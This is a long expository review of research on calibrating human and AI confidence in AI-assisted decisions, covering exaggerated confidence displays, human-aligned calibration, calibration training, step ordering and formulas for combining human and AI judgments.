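Fregosi and colleagues warn that their results show a risk in this strategy, and the results do show that people follow the AI when it is confidently wrong. But the gain of only 2 points on the puzzles is weak evidence against exaggeration, because the mismatched labels reversed the order of the AI's confidence in its answers, while exaggeration of this kind preserves that order. A greater worry is that Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants never learned whether individual answers were right, so they had no chance to discover that the AI was less reliable than it appeared.

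### How people learn an AI's scale

People who get feedback can learn to correct for an overconfident AI quite quickly. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second display of moving coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right, which it was half of the time, and immediately learned the truth. The colours were equally common, so the dots gave no real clue and participants could succeed only by learning how to interpret the AI's confidence.

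| AI's confidence scale | When to believe the AI | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a log-odds line like the one used to describe people's own calibration:

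log-odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its stated confidence. After each trial, the model changes both in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. By its estimates, people initially read a stated 50% as about 65%. After 50 trials, they read it as about 13% if the AI was overconfident and about 92% if it was underconfident.

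The reversed scale was much harder. On that scale, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% on each of the other scales. They started with the same belief that higher confidence means a better answer, and mostly came to ignore the confidence figures without ever learning to read them in reverse.

This was an easy version of the problem, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have reached 97% accuracy, and participants had no judgement of their own to combine with the AI's. They also got instant feedback, whereas a doctor who learns outcomes months later, or never, may go on believing the AI's stated confidence. Even with that feedback, participants facing the overconfident AI began at 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Calibrating the AI in advance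 spares new users those early mistakes.

### Whether exaggeration misleads the user

These results support the objection that exaggerated displays mislead people and work only while people believe them. A screen that shows 92% for answers that are right 80% of the time gives the doctor false information. If she gets prompt feedback, she will learn to read 92% as 80%, and her accuracy will fall from 82% to the 78% she reached with the calibrated display. If she discovers that the distortion was deliberate, she may stop believing the system's other figures. She may also have repeated the false figure to patients, and it may have made her surer of her own judgements, because people tend to copy an AI's confidence.

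Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead users, that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use, and that they did not study how people adapt over time. They defend the general idea of adjusting the displayed confidence as a nudge, because people have a poor intuitive sense of what 70% means and may understand it better if the screen shows a higher figure. Zou told Stanford HAI that some mistakes are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision, and that calibrated advice doesn't prevent mistakes if people ignore it.

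Zou's reply is sound on accuracy. Although exaggeration will cause some new mistakes, patients are better off if it prevents more than it causes. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about honesty or explain how the benefit would last once users learn the scale.

A designer can often get the same benefit without a false figure. Instead of a probability, the screen could show a recommendation, such as "use the AI's answer here", based on how often the doctor and the AI have each been right on similar cases. In the example, the overconfident doctor would reach 82% and the underconfident one 88% if they followed it. Feedback would give them more reason to trust the recommendation by showing that it is right more often than their own rule.

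The screen could also show a true probability that takes the doctor's answer into account. When the overconfident doctor disagrees with an AI that shows 80%, the odds are 12 to 7 in the AI's favour if their mistakes are independent, as calculated earlier. The screen could show that the AI was right in 63% of past disagreements like this one. The doctor has to understand that this figure already accounts for her own opinion, because if she compares it with her own 90% confidence, she will overrule the AI even more readily than before.

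### Fitting the AI's figure to the person's own confidence

Another reason to take the doctor's judgement into account is that a calibrated AI figure can be right on average and still mislead her about the patients she is sure of. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that this can prevent a rational person from making the best decisions. They call the doctor rational if, whenever she would treat a patient given her own confidence and the AI's, she would also treat if both were higher and everything else stayed the same.

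The following table adapts an example from their proof, with 600 patients in six equal groups. The doctor first rates the chance of illness as low, medium or high. She should treat anyone who is more likely than not to be ill.

| Doctor's own rating | Patients | Number who are ill | AI's figure | AI's figure after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| Medium | 100 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
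| Medium | 100 | 80 | 50% | 80% |
| High | 100 | 80 | 40% | 80% |
| High | 100 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| High | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |

The original AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 patients it gives a 40% chance of being ill, 120 are ill, and of the 200 it gives a 50% chance, 100 are ill. The doctor's ratings are sensible too, since 20%, 50% and 60% of the patients in her three categories are ill. Working alone, each would make the right decision for 360 patients (60%).

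The problem arises when she rates the chance of illness as high, because she should then treat the patients the AI gives 40% but not those it gives 50%. If she assumes that higher AI confidence means a higher chance of illness, the best she can do is treat everyone in the last four rows, which is right for 420 patients (70%). The best possible decisions are right for 480 (80%).

The rule describes a person who takes confidence at face value, as most people do at first. Calling it "rational" is generous, because someone who had seen the table would choose to break it. Learning to read the AI's confidence differently would be hard, because the AI's scale is partly reversed for patients she rates as high, and many people in Li and Steyvers's experiment never mastered a reversed scale.

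The designer can fix this by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. The designer groups past cases by her confidence rating and the AI's original figure, then replaces that figure with the share of patients in each group who were actually ill. This is a form of multicalibration, a technique from research on algorithmic fairness. The new figures, shown in the last column, are still calibrated, and the doctor never has to trust a lower figure over a higher one. She can treat every patient whose new figure is 80% and make the right decision for 480 patients. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call such figures human-aligned.

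In practice the alignment will be imperfect. If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the theorem guarantees that some face-value policy falls short of the best possible accuracy by at most 2.5 times the alignment error. An error of 0.02 could therefore still lower accuracy by up to five percentage points. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the doctor will find that policy. The repaired figure already includes her rating, so if she adds her opinion again, she repeats the radiologists' mistake of double counting and may treat patients she rated high despite a figure of 20%.

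The repair also needs data. Three levels of human confidence and eight of AI confidence make 24 groups. Estimating the share in each with a standard error of five percentage points can take 100 cases per group, or 2,400 in all. The doctor also has to state her confidence before she sees the AI's figure.

### Testing whether alignment helps

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People who saw the AI's confidence outperformed the AI alone on only one task, identifying cities, which had the best alignment. The difference was slight (84.7 against 84.4, on a scale where guessing scores 50). The other tasks fit the pattern less well. People almost matched the AI on the income task, which had the worst alignment, but fell almost five points short on the paintings, where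 alignment was much better. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes their follow-up experiment on 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black, and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated, but for each confidence level it showed, half of the piles held more red cards than that level implied and half held fewer.

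Players could use the cards they saw as a clue to which kind of pile it was. One group saw a fair sample, and a second saw a sample that exaggerated the clue. A third saw a misleading sample, with extra red cards whenever the pile held fewer than the AI's figure implied. The largest alignment errors in the three groups were 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20.

When players' first guess was not the pile's majority colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to it more often than those in the third, by at least 15 percentage points. But the groups had seen different cards, so part of that difference may come from what the players knew rather than from alignment. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its players saw the same kind of misleading sample as the third group, but with AI figures that the researchers had repaired using data from 302 other players. The repair reduced the largest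 alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the majority colour about 2 percentage points more often than the third group did. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The measured benefit of realigning an AI is therefore small so far, though a more complete repair might help more.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. Suppose a doctor distinguishes four levels of her own confidence and the AI shows one of ten confidence figures for each case. Without alignment, the right decision could differ unpredictably across the 40 combinations, and she would have to learn them one by one. With perfect alignment, she has to learn only one cut-off for each of her four levels, and she should treat the patient whenever the AI's figure is above it.

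In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) express this as a theorem about regret, which is how much a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Without alignment, even the best learning method will in some situations have regret that grows at least in proportion to √(40T) after T cases. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to at most a multiple of √(4T log T), and this limit doesn't depend on how many different confidence figures the AI can show. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so we can't use it to predict how many cases a doctor would need.

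Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the theory by running learning algorithms on the records of the card game and the four earlier tasks. Even though alignment was imperfect, algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except on the income task, where the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI's figure. No people took part in this test, so it doesn't show that doctors would learn faster. The theory also assumes that learners see the outcome whatever they decide, but doctors often can't tell whether treatment would have helped an untreated patient.

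A clinic with too few cases to align its AI can still reduce what doctors have to learn by showing fewer confidence levels. With three colours instead of ten figures, doctors have 12 combinations to learn instead of 40.

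## Correcting the person's confidence: training and the order of steps

If a doctor says she is 90% sure of her answers but is right 70% of the time, changing what the AI shows doesn't directly correct her overconfidence. A designer can also try to lower her confidence, either by training her before she uses the system or by adding steps to each decision. Training often makes people less sure of themselves, but it is much harder to teach them which answers to be less sure about.

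### Why learning the right answer is often not enough

Outcome feedback, which tells people after each question whether they were right, doesn't show them how sure they should have been. Suppose a doctor is right only 70% of the time when she is 90% sure of a diagnosis. To discover this, she has to remember which diagnoses she gave 90%, count the mistakes among them, and notice that there are three in ten instead of one. Even then, she could blame bad luck, because a doctor who really is right 90% of the time will make three or more mistakes in about 7% of sets of ten cases.

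Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested feedback in two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. Some learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block saw their percentage of correct answers, but their calibration did not improve.

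Outcome feedback may work better when the answer is a quantity. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, showed people the actual inflation rate after they had forecast it. This reduced their overconfidence and their tendency to forecast too high, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. One likely reason is that people can see from the actual figure how far off they were and in which direction, not only that they were wrong. For example, someone who forecast 6% and learns that inflation was 2% knows that her forecast was four percentage points too high.

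### Feedback about a person's own calibration

Performance feedback shows people how their confidence compares with their accuracy, so they don't have to work it out themselves. For example, it might show that they were right on 70% of the answers they were 90% confident in. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes a study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people answered 200 two-choice questions per session, then spent five to ten minutes discussing their own calibration curve. Their calibration clearly improved, mostly because of the first session.

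Performance feedback has done little to improve discrimination. In Stone and Opel's study, which used questions about art history, participants who received performance feedback became less overconfident but no better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants who instead received information about the subject improved their discrimination but became more overconfident. *The effects of feedback and training* (1992) reports that forecasters who received performance feedback switched to rounder probabilities, and some used fewer distinct values. People can evidently change how they report confidence without learning anything new about the cases.

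Performance feedback doesn't always improve calibration either. A third group in Martin and Mandel's experiments received a score for each answer, based partly on their confidence, and learned after each block whether they had been over- or underconfident, but their calibration did not improve. Martin and Mandel note that successful training has usually involved intensive sessions with experienced instructors. People may need someone to explain what the feedback means and how to act on it, although these experiments didn't test that.

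### Learning to spot AI-written text

Outcome feedback worked much better in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of short texts and chose which one a person had written. They started with some wrong assumptions about AI text, including how stiff it is and how easy it is to read. People who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who did not. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident, and at the top of the confidence scale they did worse than guessing. Feedback largely removed this problem.

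The results probably differ from Martin and Mandel's because of what people could learn. A mistaken belief about AI writing affects judgements of many pairs of texts, so each correction helps with the next pair. Learning which of two cities is larger barely helps people compare the next two.

Feedback also didn't make the participants less confident. Average confidence was 4.2 out of 7 with feedback and 4.3 without it. Their confidence became better justified because they got better at the task. Since they rated confidence from 1 to 7 instead of giving probabilities, the experiment can't show whether they were well calibrated. There was only weak evidence that greater confidence went with greater accuracy when participants received feedback.

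Designers can therefore expect outcome feedback to help most when users rely on a misleading cue that appears in many cases. If users already know the right cues but report too much confidence, feedback about their calibration is more promising.

### What short courses have achieved

The best evidence of lasting improvement comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. Some forecasters received about an hour of training in how to start from the frequency of similar events, average several opinions, use statistical models, and avoid both overconfidence and excessive caution.

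That hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. The absolute gain was small, however, because the forecasters were already well calibrated, with average overconfidence of about 3 percentage points. Training combined with teamwork reduced overconfidence to 1 point. The forecasters kept making forecasts for months, which may have helped them retain what they had learned.

Even shorter training can help. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) found that less than 30 minutes of challenging practice modestly reduced overconfidence among business students forecasting football games. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. When these officials gave statements a 90% chance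 of being true, the statements were true less than 60% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

Simple advice to be less sure suits a group like that, but it can harm people who are already too cautious. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The analysts learned to check their stated confidence by imagining a choice between winning $1,000 if their answer was right and spinning a wheel that paid $1,000 with a probability equal to that confidence. Anyone who preferred the wheel should lower their stated confidence, and anyone who preferred to bet on the answer should raise it. They also practised a "premortem", in which they assumed an answer was wrong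 and explained why.

The analysts' 90% ranges for city populations were too narrow before the course and much better calibrated after it. On true-or-false questions about the same subject, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Those who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. The study had no comparison group, but the pattern supports Kelly and Mandel's conclusion that the course lowered confidence generally instead of improving the analysts' sense of when they were right. The course's examples and exercises mostly concerned overconfidence.

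Designers should therefore find out which way users err on the actual task before choosing a course, rather than rely on a profession's reputation. The security officials were overconfident in a quick survey, but *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites an analysis that found 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit to be underconfident.

### Learning caution from an AI

An AI's confidence figures can also serve as training. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested this with 300 novices, who judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts. They first studied 40 examples, then judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 cells and saw an AI's output after each one. Finally, they judged new cells with no AI and no feedback, for a chance of a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

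Everyone saw the same AI, which was about 94% accurate, and knew how accurate it was. The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 100 and showed each group a different version of its output:

- The original probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate AI. The researchers did not soften them on purpose. The AI had learned to predict people's average probability judgements, so its figures reflected human uncertainty.
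- The recalibrated probabilities matched the AI's accuracy. More than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%.
- The third version gave only a classification, "blast" or "non-blast".

The table compares the first phase with the final test. Calibration error is the reliability part of the Brier score, and alpha is the slope in the log-odds model. An alpha of 1 is ideal, and lower values mean the probabilities are too extreme.

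| AI output | Calibration error | Alpha | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.063 to 0.041 | 0.29 to 0.55 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062, little change | 0.28, little change | 3.0 points |
| Classification only | 0.067, little change | 0.29 to 0.33 | 2.6 points |

Only the cautious probabilities clearly improved calibration. If we ignore the small general bias towards "non-blast", a stated 90% from this group corresponded to an actual probability of about 65% before they saw the AI and about 77% afterwards. They were still overconfident, but much less so. All three groups became slightly more accurate, with no clear difference between them.

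The participants seem to have learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells to be less certain about. The researchers checked this by adjusting everyone's probabilities for a general tendency to be too extreme. If people had learned to recognise difficult cells, their adjusted probabilities should have separated blasts from other cells better than before. The separation improved only slightly, and no more in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw none. Discrimination measured by the Brier score rose a little among people who saw the cautious figures, but not clearly more than in the other groups.

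This explains why the well-calibrated AI was a poor example for novices to learn from. An AI that is right 94% of the time should usually be much more confident than a novice who is right 70% of the time. Novices who copied the recalibrated figures would have remained overconfident. The cautious figures happened to be closer to the confidence novices could justify. By the same reasoning, they might worsen an underconfident expert's calibration, although the researchers didn't test any experts.

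The final test took place in the same session, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts. The experiment also didn't test whether participants got better at deciding when to accept AI advice. A clinic could try the method by showing cautious figures in a clearly labelled training exercise and calibrated ones during real work. The researchers likewise advise keeping the accurate probability available and disclosing any change made for teaching.

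### Trading one reliance error for the other

When training lowers someone's confidence on every case, they reject less good advice but may accept more bad advice. Suppose a doctor is right on 60% of 200 hard cases and 90% of 200 easy ones, but says she is 80% sure of every answer. An AI is right on 75% of each kind and always shows 75% confidence. Its mistakes are independent of hers, and she follows whichever answer has the higher confidence.

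| Her stated confidence | Right advice she rejects | Wrong advice she accepts instead of her own right answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every case | 75 cases | 0 cases | 75% |
| 70% on every case | 0 cases | 75 cases | 75% |
| 60% on hard cases, 90% on easy ones | 15 cases | 30 cases | 82.5% |

A course that lowers her confidence by ten points eliminates under-reliance, but she gains nothing because she now abandons 75 right answers. A designer who measured only how often she rejected good advice would think the course had worked perfectly. She does better only if she learns to be less sure on hard cases and more sure on easy ones.

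Lowering a person's confidence across the board can still help if she overrates herself on every kind of case and the AI is more accurate than she is, as with the clinic's original doctor. But designers need to count both kinds of reliance error, separately for easy and hard cases.

### Three ways to correct confidence

Ma and colleagues compared ways of correcting people's confidence on their income-prediction task. They began with a framework in which a person's confidence in an answer "matches" its correctness if the person is confident and right, or unsure and wrong. A person who is confident but wrong is overconfident, and one who is unsure but right is underconfident. The same labels apply to the AI. In their first experiment, people made more wrong final decisions when their own confidence did not match the correctness of their first answer.

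The framework is useful for finding where decisions go wrong, but a mismatch on one case doesn't prove poor calibration. A well-calibrated person who is 60% confident should be right six times in ten, and the framework counts all six correct answers as underconfident. The AI in these experiments was well calibrated, yet it was unsure but right on six of the 20 cases and confident but wrong on one.

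Ma and colleagues then tested three methods on 241 people working without AI:

- People who had to "think the opposite" answered two questions before stating their confidence. They named features of the profile that favoured the other prediction, and gave the most likely reason that they might be wrong.
- People in the betting group could stake up to ten coins on each prediction, and won or lost the amount they staked. Two hundred coins were worth $1.
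- People in the feedback group first made 20 extra predictions. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident. They then saw a summary of their accuracy, average confidence and calibration curve, and received no more feedback during the main task.

The table compares each group with people who received no correction.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration | Extra work | User experience |
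|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Higher | Better | Two questions per case | More demanding and complex, and people tended to like it less |
| Betting | Higher | No clear change | One bet per case | No worse |
| Calibration feedback | Higher | Better | One session of 20 cases | No worse |

The payoff may explain why betting failed to improve calibration. Someone who is 55% sure would gain one coin on average by staking ten, and nothing by staking none. Anyone who wants the most coins should therefore stake all ten whenever they are more than 50% sure, so the bet gives them no reason to distinguish 55% from 95%. The stakes were also tiny, at five cents or less per prediction.

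The older finding that writing down an opposing reason improves calibration supports asking people to think the opposite. But Kelly and Mandel note that other research has found little support for methods that ask people to consider alternatives to their best guess. People in the uncorrected group thought their confidence was more appropriate than people in the feedback and think-the-opposite groups did, even though it was less accurate, so users' opinions are a poor test of whether a correction works.

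### Calibration feedback followed by AI advice

Ma and colleagues tested only the feedback method with AI advice, so we can't tell from their experiments how betting or thinking the opposite affects reliance on AI. In the experiment with AI advice, which was their last, 57 people took the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then predicted incomes with advice from an AI that showed its confidence and was right 75% of the time.

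People who took the session were better calibrated and made more accurate final decisions. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. Under-reliance on the AI fell, but over-reliance did not clearly change.

It is less certain that the session improved how people used the AI's advice. Those who took it were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, more often than those who did not. Ma and colleagues count every wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI was right, so people who start out more accurate will appear to under-rely less even if they treat advice the same way. The session did not clearly improve final accuracy on cases where people initially disagreed with the AI. The session also gave people 20 more examples with known answers, which may have taught them about incomes as well as about their own confidence.

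Following the more confident party can also lead to mistakes. People who had taken the session made more mistakes than the others when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. The session helped when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, so Ma and colleagues recommend checking the AI's calibration before correcting the user's. The AI's discrimination matters just as much, because even a calibrated AI can be confidently wrong.

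### Answering before seeing the advice

All of these corrections depend on the person forming an answer before she sees the AI's. This order lets the system record her confidence before the AI's answer can influence it. But once she has committed to an answer, she may be reluctant to change it.

In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products after reading an AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. The AI summary had more influence when people read it first, whereas the reviews had similar influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes affected them more. The experiment measured opinions, not accuracy, so it can't show which order leads to better decisions. It suggests that people who see an AI's answer first may not notice how much it has influenced them.

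Two experiments on visual reasoning puzzles suggest the opposite danger, that people who answer first may rely too little on the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people answered each puzzle before they saw the AI's answer. They were right 37% of the time at first and 50% after seeing it, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. In the other experiment, people saw the AI's answer immediately. The AI was right on 60% of those puzzles, and the groups who saw its answers were right on 54% to 61%, compared with 25% for people without AI.

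People who answered first may have held on to too many wrong answers. But the two experiments used different puzzles and AIs of different accuracy, so the order of steps may not explain the contrast. To find out, a designer would have to randomly assign users to answer before or after seeing the same advice, then compare final accuracy and both kinds of reliance error.

### Pauses and forced reflection

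A designer can also make people wait or think before they accept or reject advice. A pause alone gives them time but no reason to look for evidence against their answer. Like Oskamp's judges, a doctor who spends the pause rereading the file could end up more confident but no more accurate. Asking her how she might be wrong makes better use of the pause.

The evidence on delays is limited. Ma and colleagues describe a system by Rastogi and colleagues that varied decision time to encourage more careful thought when the AI was unsure. They add that designs based on showing or using the AI's confidence have not consistently improved reliance or performance. Guided reflection looks more promising. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting diabetes in which reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy when people also saw the AI's explanations, though this doesn't show what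 reflection would achieve alone.

Forced reflection also takes effort on every case. A clinic could limit it to cases where the doctor and the AI disagree. In the first clinic example, they would disagree about roughly 38 of every 100 patients, so the doctor would answer the extra questions less than half as often. But nobody would reconsider the six patients about whom both were wrong.

The wording of the question matters too. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, recommends asking colleagues "How sure are you?" instead of "Are you sure?", because the second question pressures them to say yes. The same advice could apply to a confirmation box a doctor sees before overruling an AI.

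### Showing the answer before the explanation

Showing advice in stages helps a designer see what each part of it does. In the experiment with 27 people, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence three times for each puzzle:

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

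The AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only with the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. If they had seen both together, the designer might have credited the explanation with the whole improvement. But the extra stages take time, so they may suit a trial better than everyday use.

Explanations can be much more useful on other tasks. The same researchers gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six correctly. All four groups saw its answers, and three also saw something else.

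| Advice | Final answer wrong when AI was right | Final answer wrong when AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 37.5% | 72.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 45.0% | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 31.7% | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 10.8% | 52.5% | 72.5% |

The middle columns measure under-reliance and over-reliance, as Ma and colleagues define them. People who saw the AI's explanation had the lowest rates of both and were more accurate than the AI alone. They also gave its explanations the highest average ratings for clarity and trust. This may be because readers can check a written argument step by step, which is harder with an explanation of a visual pattern. But each group had only 20 people, and the two tasks used different AI models, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference.

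A designer can run a staged trial with real users before deciding whether to include explanations. If confidence rises after the explanation but accuracy doesn't, the designer should leave the explanation out or show it only on request. If users correct more of their own mistakes and more of the AI's, there is a good case for showing it with every answer.

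## Using a person's stated confidence as data

Even if a doctor is given training or made to reflect, she still has to weigh the AI's advice against her own opinion. A designer can have the system do this instead. It records her answer and her confidence before she sees the AI's output, corrects her confidence using her past record, and combines the two answers with a formula. This works however overconfident she is, as long as her overconfidence is consistent.

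### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely beforehand. The doctor is 90% confident in A, the AI gives B a 75% chance, and their errors are independent. Bayes's rule then combines the two judgements by adding their log-odds, counting evidence for A as positive and evidence for B as negative.

| Treatment of the doctor's 90% | Doctor's log-odds | AI's log-odds | Sum | Chance of A |
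|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 2.20 | −1.10 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Log-odds halved | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 | 50% |

Taken at face value, the doctor's odds of 9 to 1 for A outweigh the AI's 3 to 1 against it. But if her record shows that her log-odds should be halved (an alpha of 0.5 in the log-odds model), her 90% becomes 75%, or 3 to 1, and the two judgements cancel out. The clinic should then order another test or ask a second reader.

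If one answer is more common than the other, each party's figure already includes that fact, so the formula has to subtract it once to avoid counting it twice. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and the doctor and the AI each put this patient's chance at 50%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 4:1, or 80%, which is higher than either party's figure.

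### When both make the same mistakes

The formula treats agreement as strong confirmation. If the doctor's corrected figure and the AI's both gave A a 75% chance, it would give 90%. But if both had relied on the same shadow on an X-ray, the chance would still be 75%.

Most pairs lie somewhere between these extremes. Consider a doctor who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, and suppose that both now give calibrated confidence that varies from case to case. In a simple model, each receives a signal with normally distributed noise, and the two sets of noise are correlated to some degree. The best weight for the doctor's log-odds is

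(1 − r × m/h) / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation, and h and m are the average strengths of the doctor's and the AI's signals relative to the noise (0.52 and 0.84 here). Exchanging h and m gives the AI's weight.

| Correlation | Doctor's weight | AI's weight | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 82.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 80.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 80.0% |

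The pair gains almost four percentage points over the AI alone if their errors are independent, and less than one point if the correlation is 0.4. A system that ignored a correlation of 0.6 and gave both full weight would be right 78.8% of the time, less often than the AI alone. The doctor also adds less when the AI is more accurate. If the AI were right 90% of the time, her weight would fall to zero at a correlation of about 0.41.

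### Experiments with recorded answers

The best-known estimate of this correlation comes from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 145 people identified objects in photographs distorted by noise, choosing from 16 categories and rating their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, all now old, classified the same pictures. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. Because the correlation between a person and a network is lower, a person can gain more from a weaker machine than from an equally good colleague.

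Steyvers and colleagues also tested how much each party's confidence contributed to the accuracy of the pair:

| What the formula used | Least noisy pictures | Noisiest pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Answers and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Answers and network confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Answers and both | 92.7% | 72.2% |

Human confidence added up to five points when the formula used it alone, but no more than 1.5 points at these two noise levels when the formula already included the network's confidence. The networks had an advantage because they gave a probability for each of the 16 categories, while people gave a single rating. Pairs of one person and one network beat both pairs of people and pairs of networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate.

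A much simpler formula can do the same job. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, give each party's confidence a plus sign if it chose A and a minus sign if it chose B, then fit:

log-odds of A = b₀ + b₁ × person's signed confidence + b₂ × AI's signed confidence

The weights come from past cases with known answers, so one calculation both corrects and combines the confidence of the person and the AI. They don't need to use the same scale. In one test, people reported their confidence on a slider, while the AI's confidence was the difference in how predictable two pieces of text were to it.

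In that test, 171 neuroscientists read two versions of a study's abstract and tried to pick the one with the real results. They were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high. Three Llama 2 language models did better than the experts overall, yet adding an expert improved every combination of models. When Yáñez and colleagues removed the confidence ratings, adding an expert no longer reliably helped. On the noisy photographs, though, removing confidence made no difference to teams of people and networks. A designer should test whether confidence ratings help before asking busy people to give one on every case.

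Results with a newer model are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* recalibrated the confidence of both GPT-5-mini and human participants, then used it to choose between their answers. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. On 8.9% of the questions the AI was wrong and people were right, so choosing perfectly between them would have gained about 20 times as much. The AI's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers, which recalibration cannot fix. In the fact-checking experiment, too, combining people's answers with the AI's barely improved the sorting of cases.

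*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) explains part of the difficulty by proving that above a certain correlation between errors, combining answers by confidence can't beat the better party. This limit falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of one less than the number of options, so with 16 options it is about a quarter of what it is with two.

A new system also lacks the past cases needed to set the weights. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that people can apply a language model to a new task immediately, without knowing how well it will perform. The formula's weights are guesses until the clinic has enough results.

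### Which reviewers add value to a capable AI

If an AI is usually right, an employer may want to keep only the reviewers who still improve its work. Sinha and Pandey (2026) studied this in *Knowing What You Know*, using six months of logs from an accounting system whose AI categorises financial transactions. The logs covered 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers, who confirmed the AI's category 71% of the time. Sinha and Pandey inferred the bookkeepers' confidence from their behaviour, without asking them how confident they were. They gave high scores to reviewers who worked at a steady pace, seldom revised their own decisions and behaved consistently.

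The behavioural score was misleading. Among reviewers who rarely revised their decisions, one group scored 70, and 99.2% of its corrections stood. Another group scored higher, at 76, but only 5.2% of its corrections stood because colleagues overturned the rest. Sinha and Pandey call the second group overconfident and conclude that decisive behaviour is a sign of expertise only if the decisions turn out to be right.

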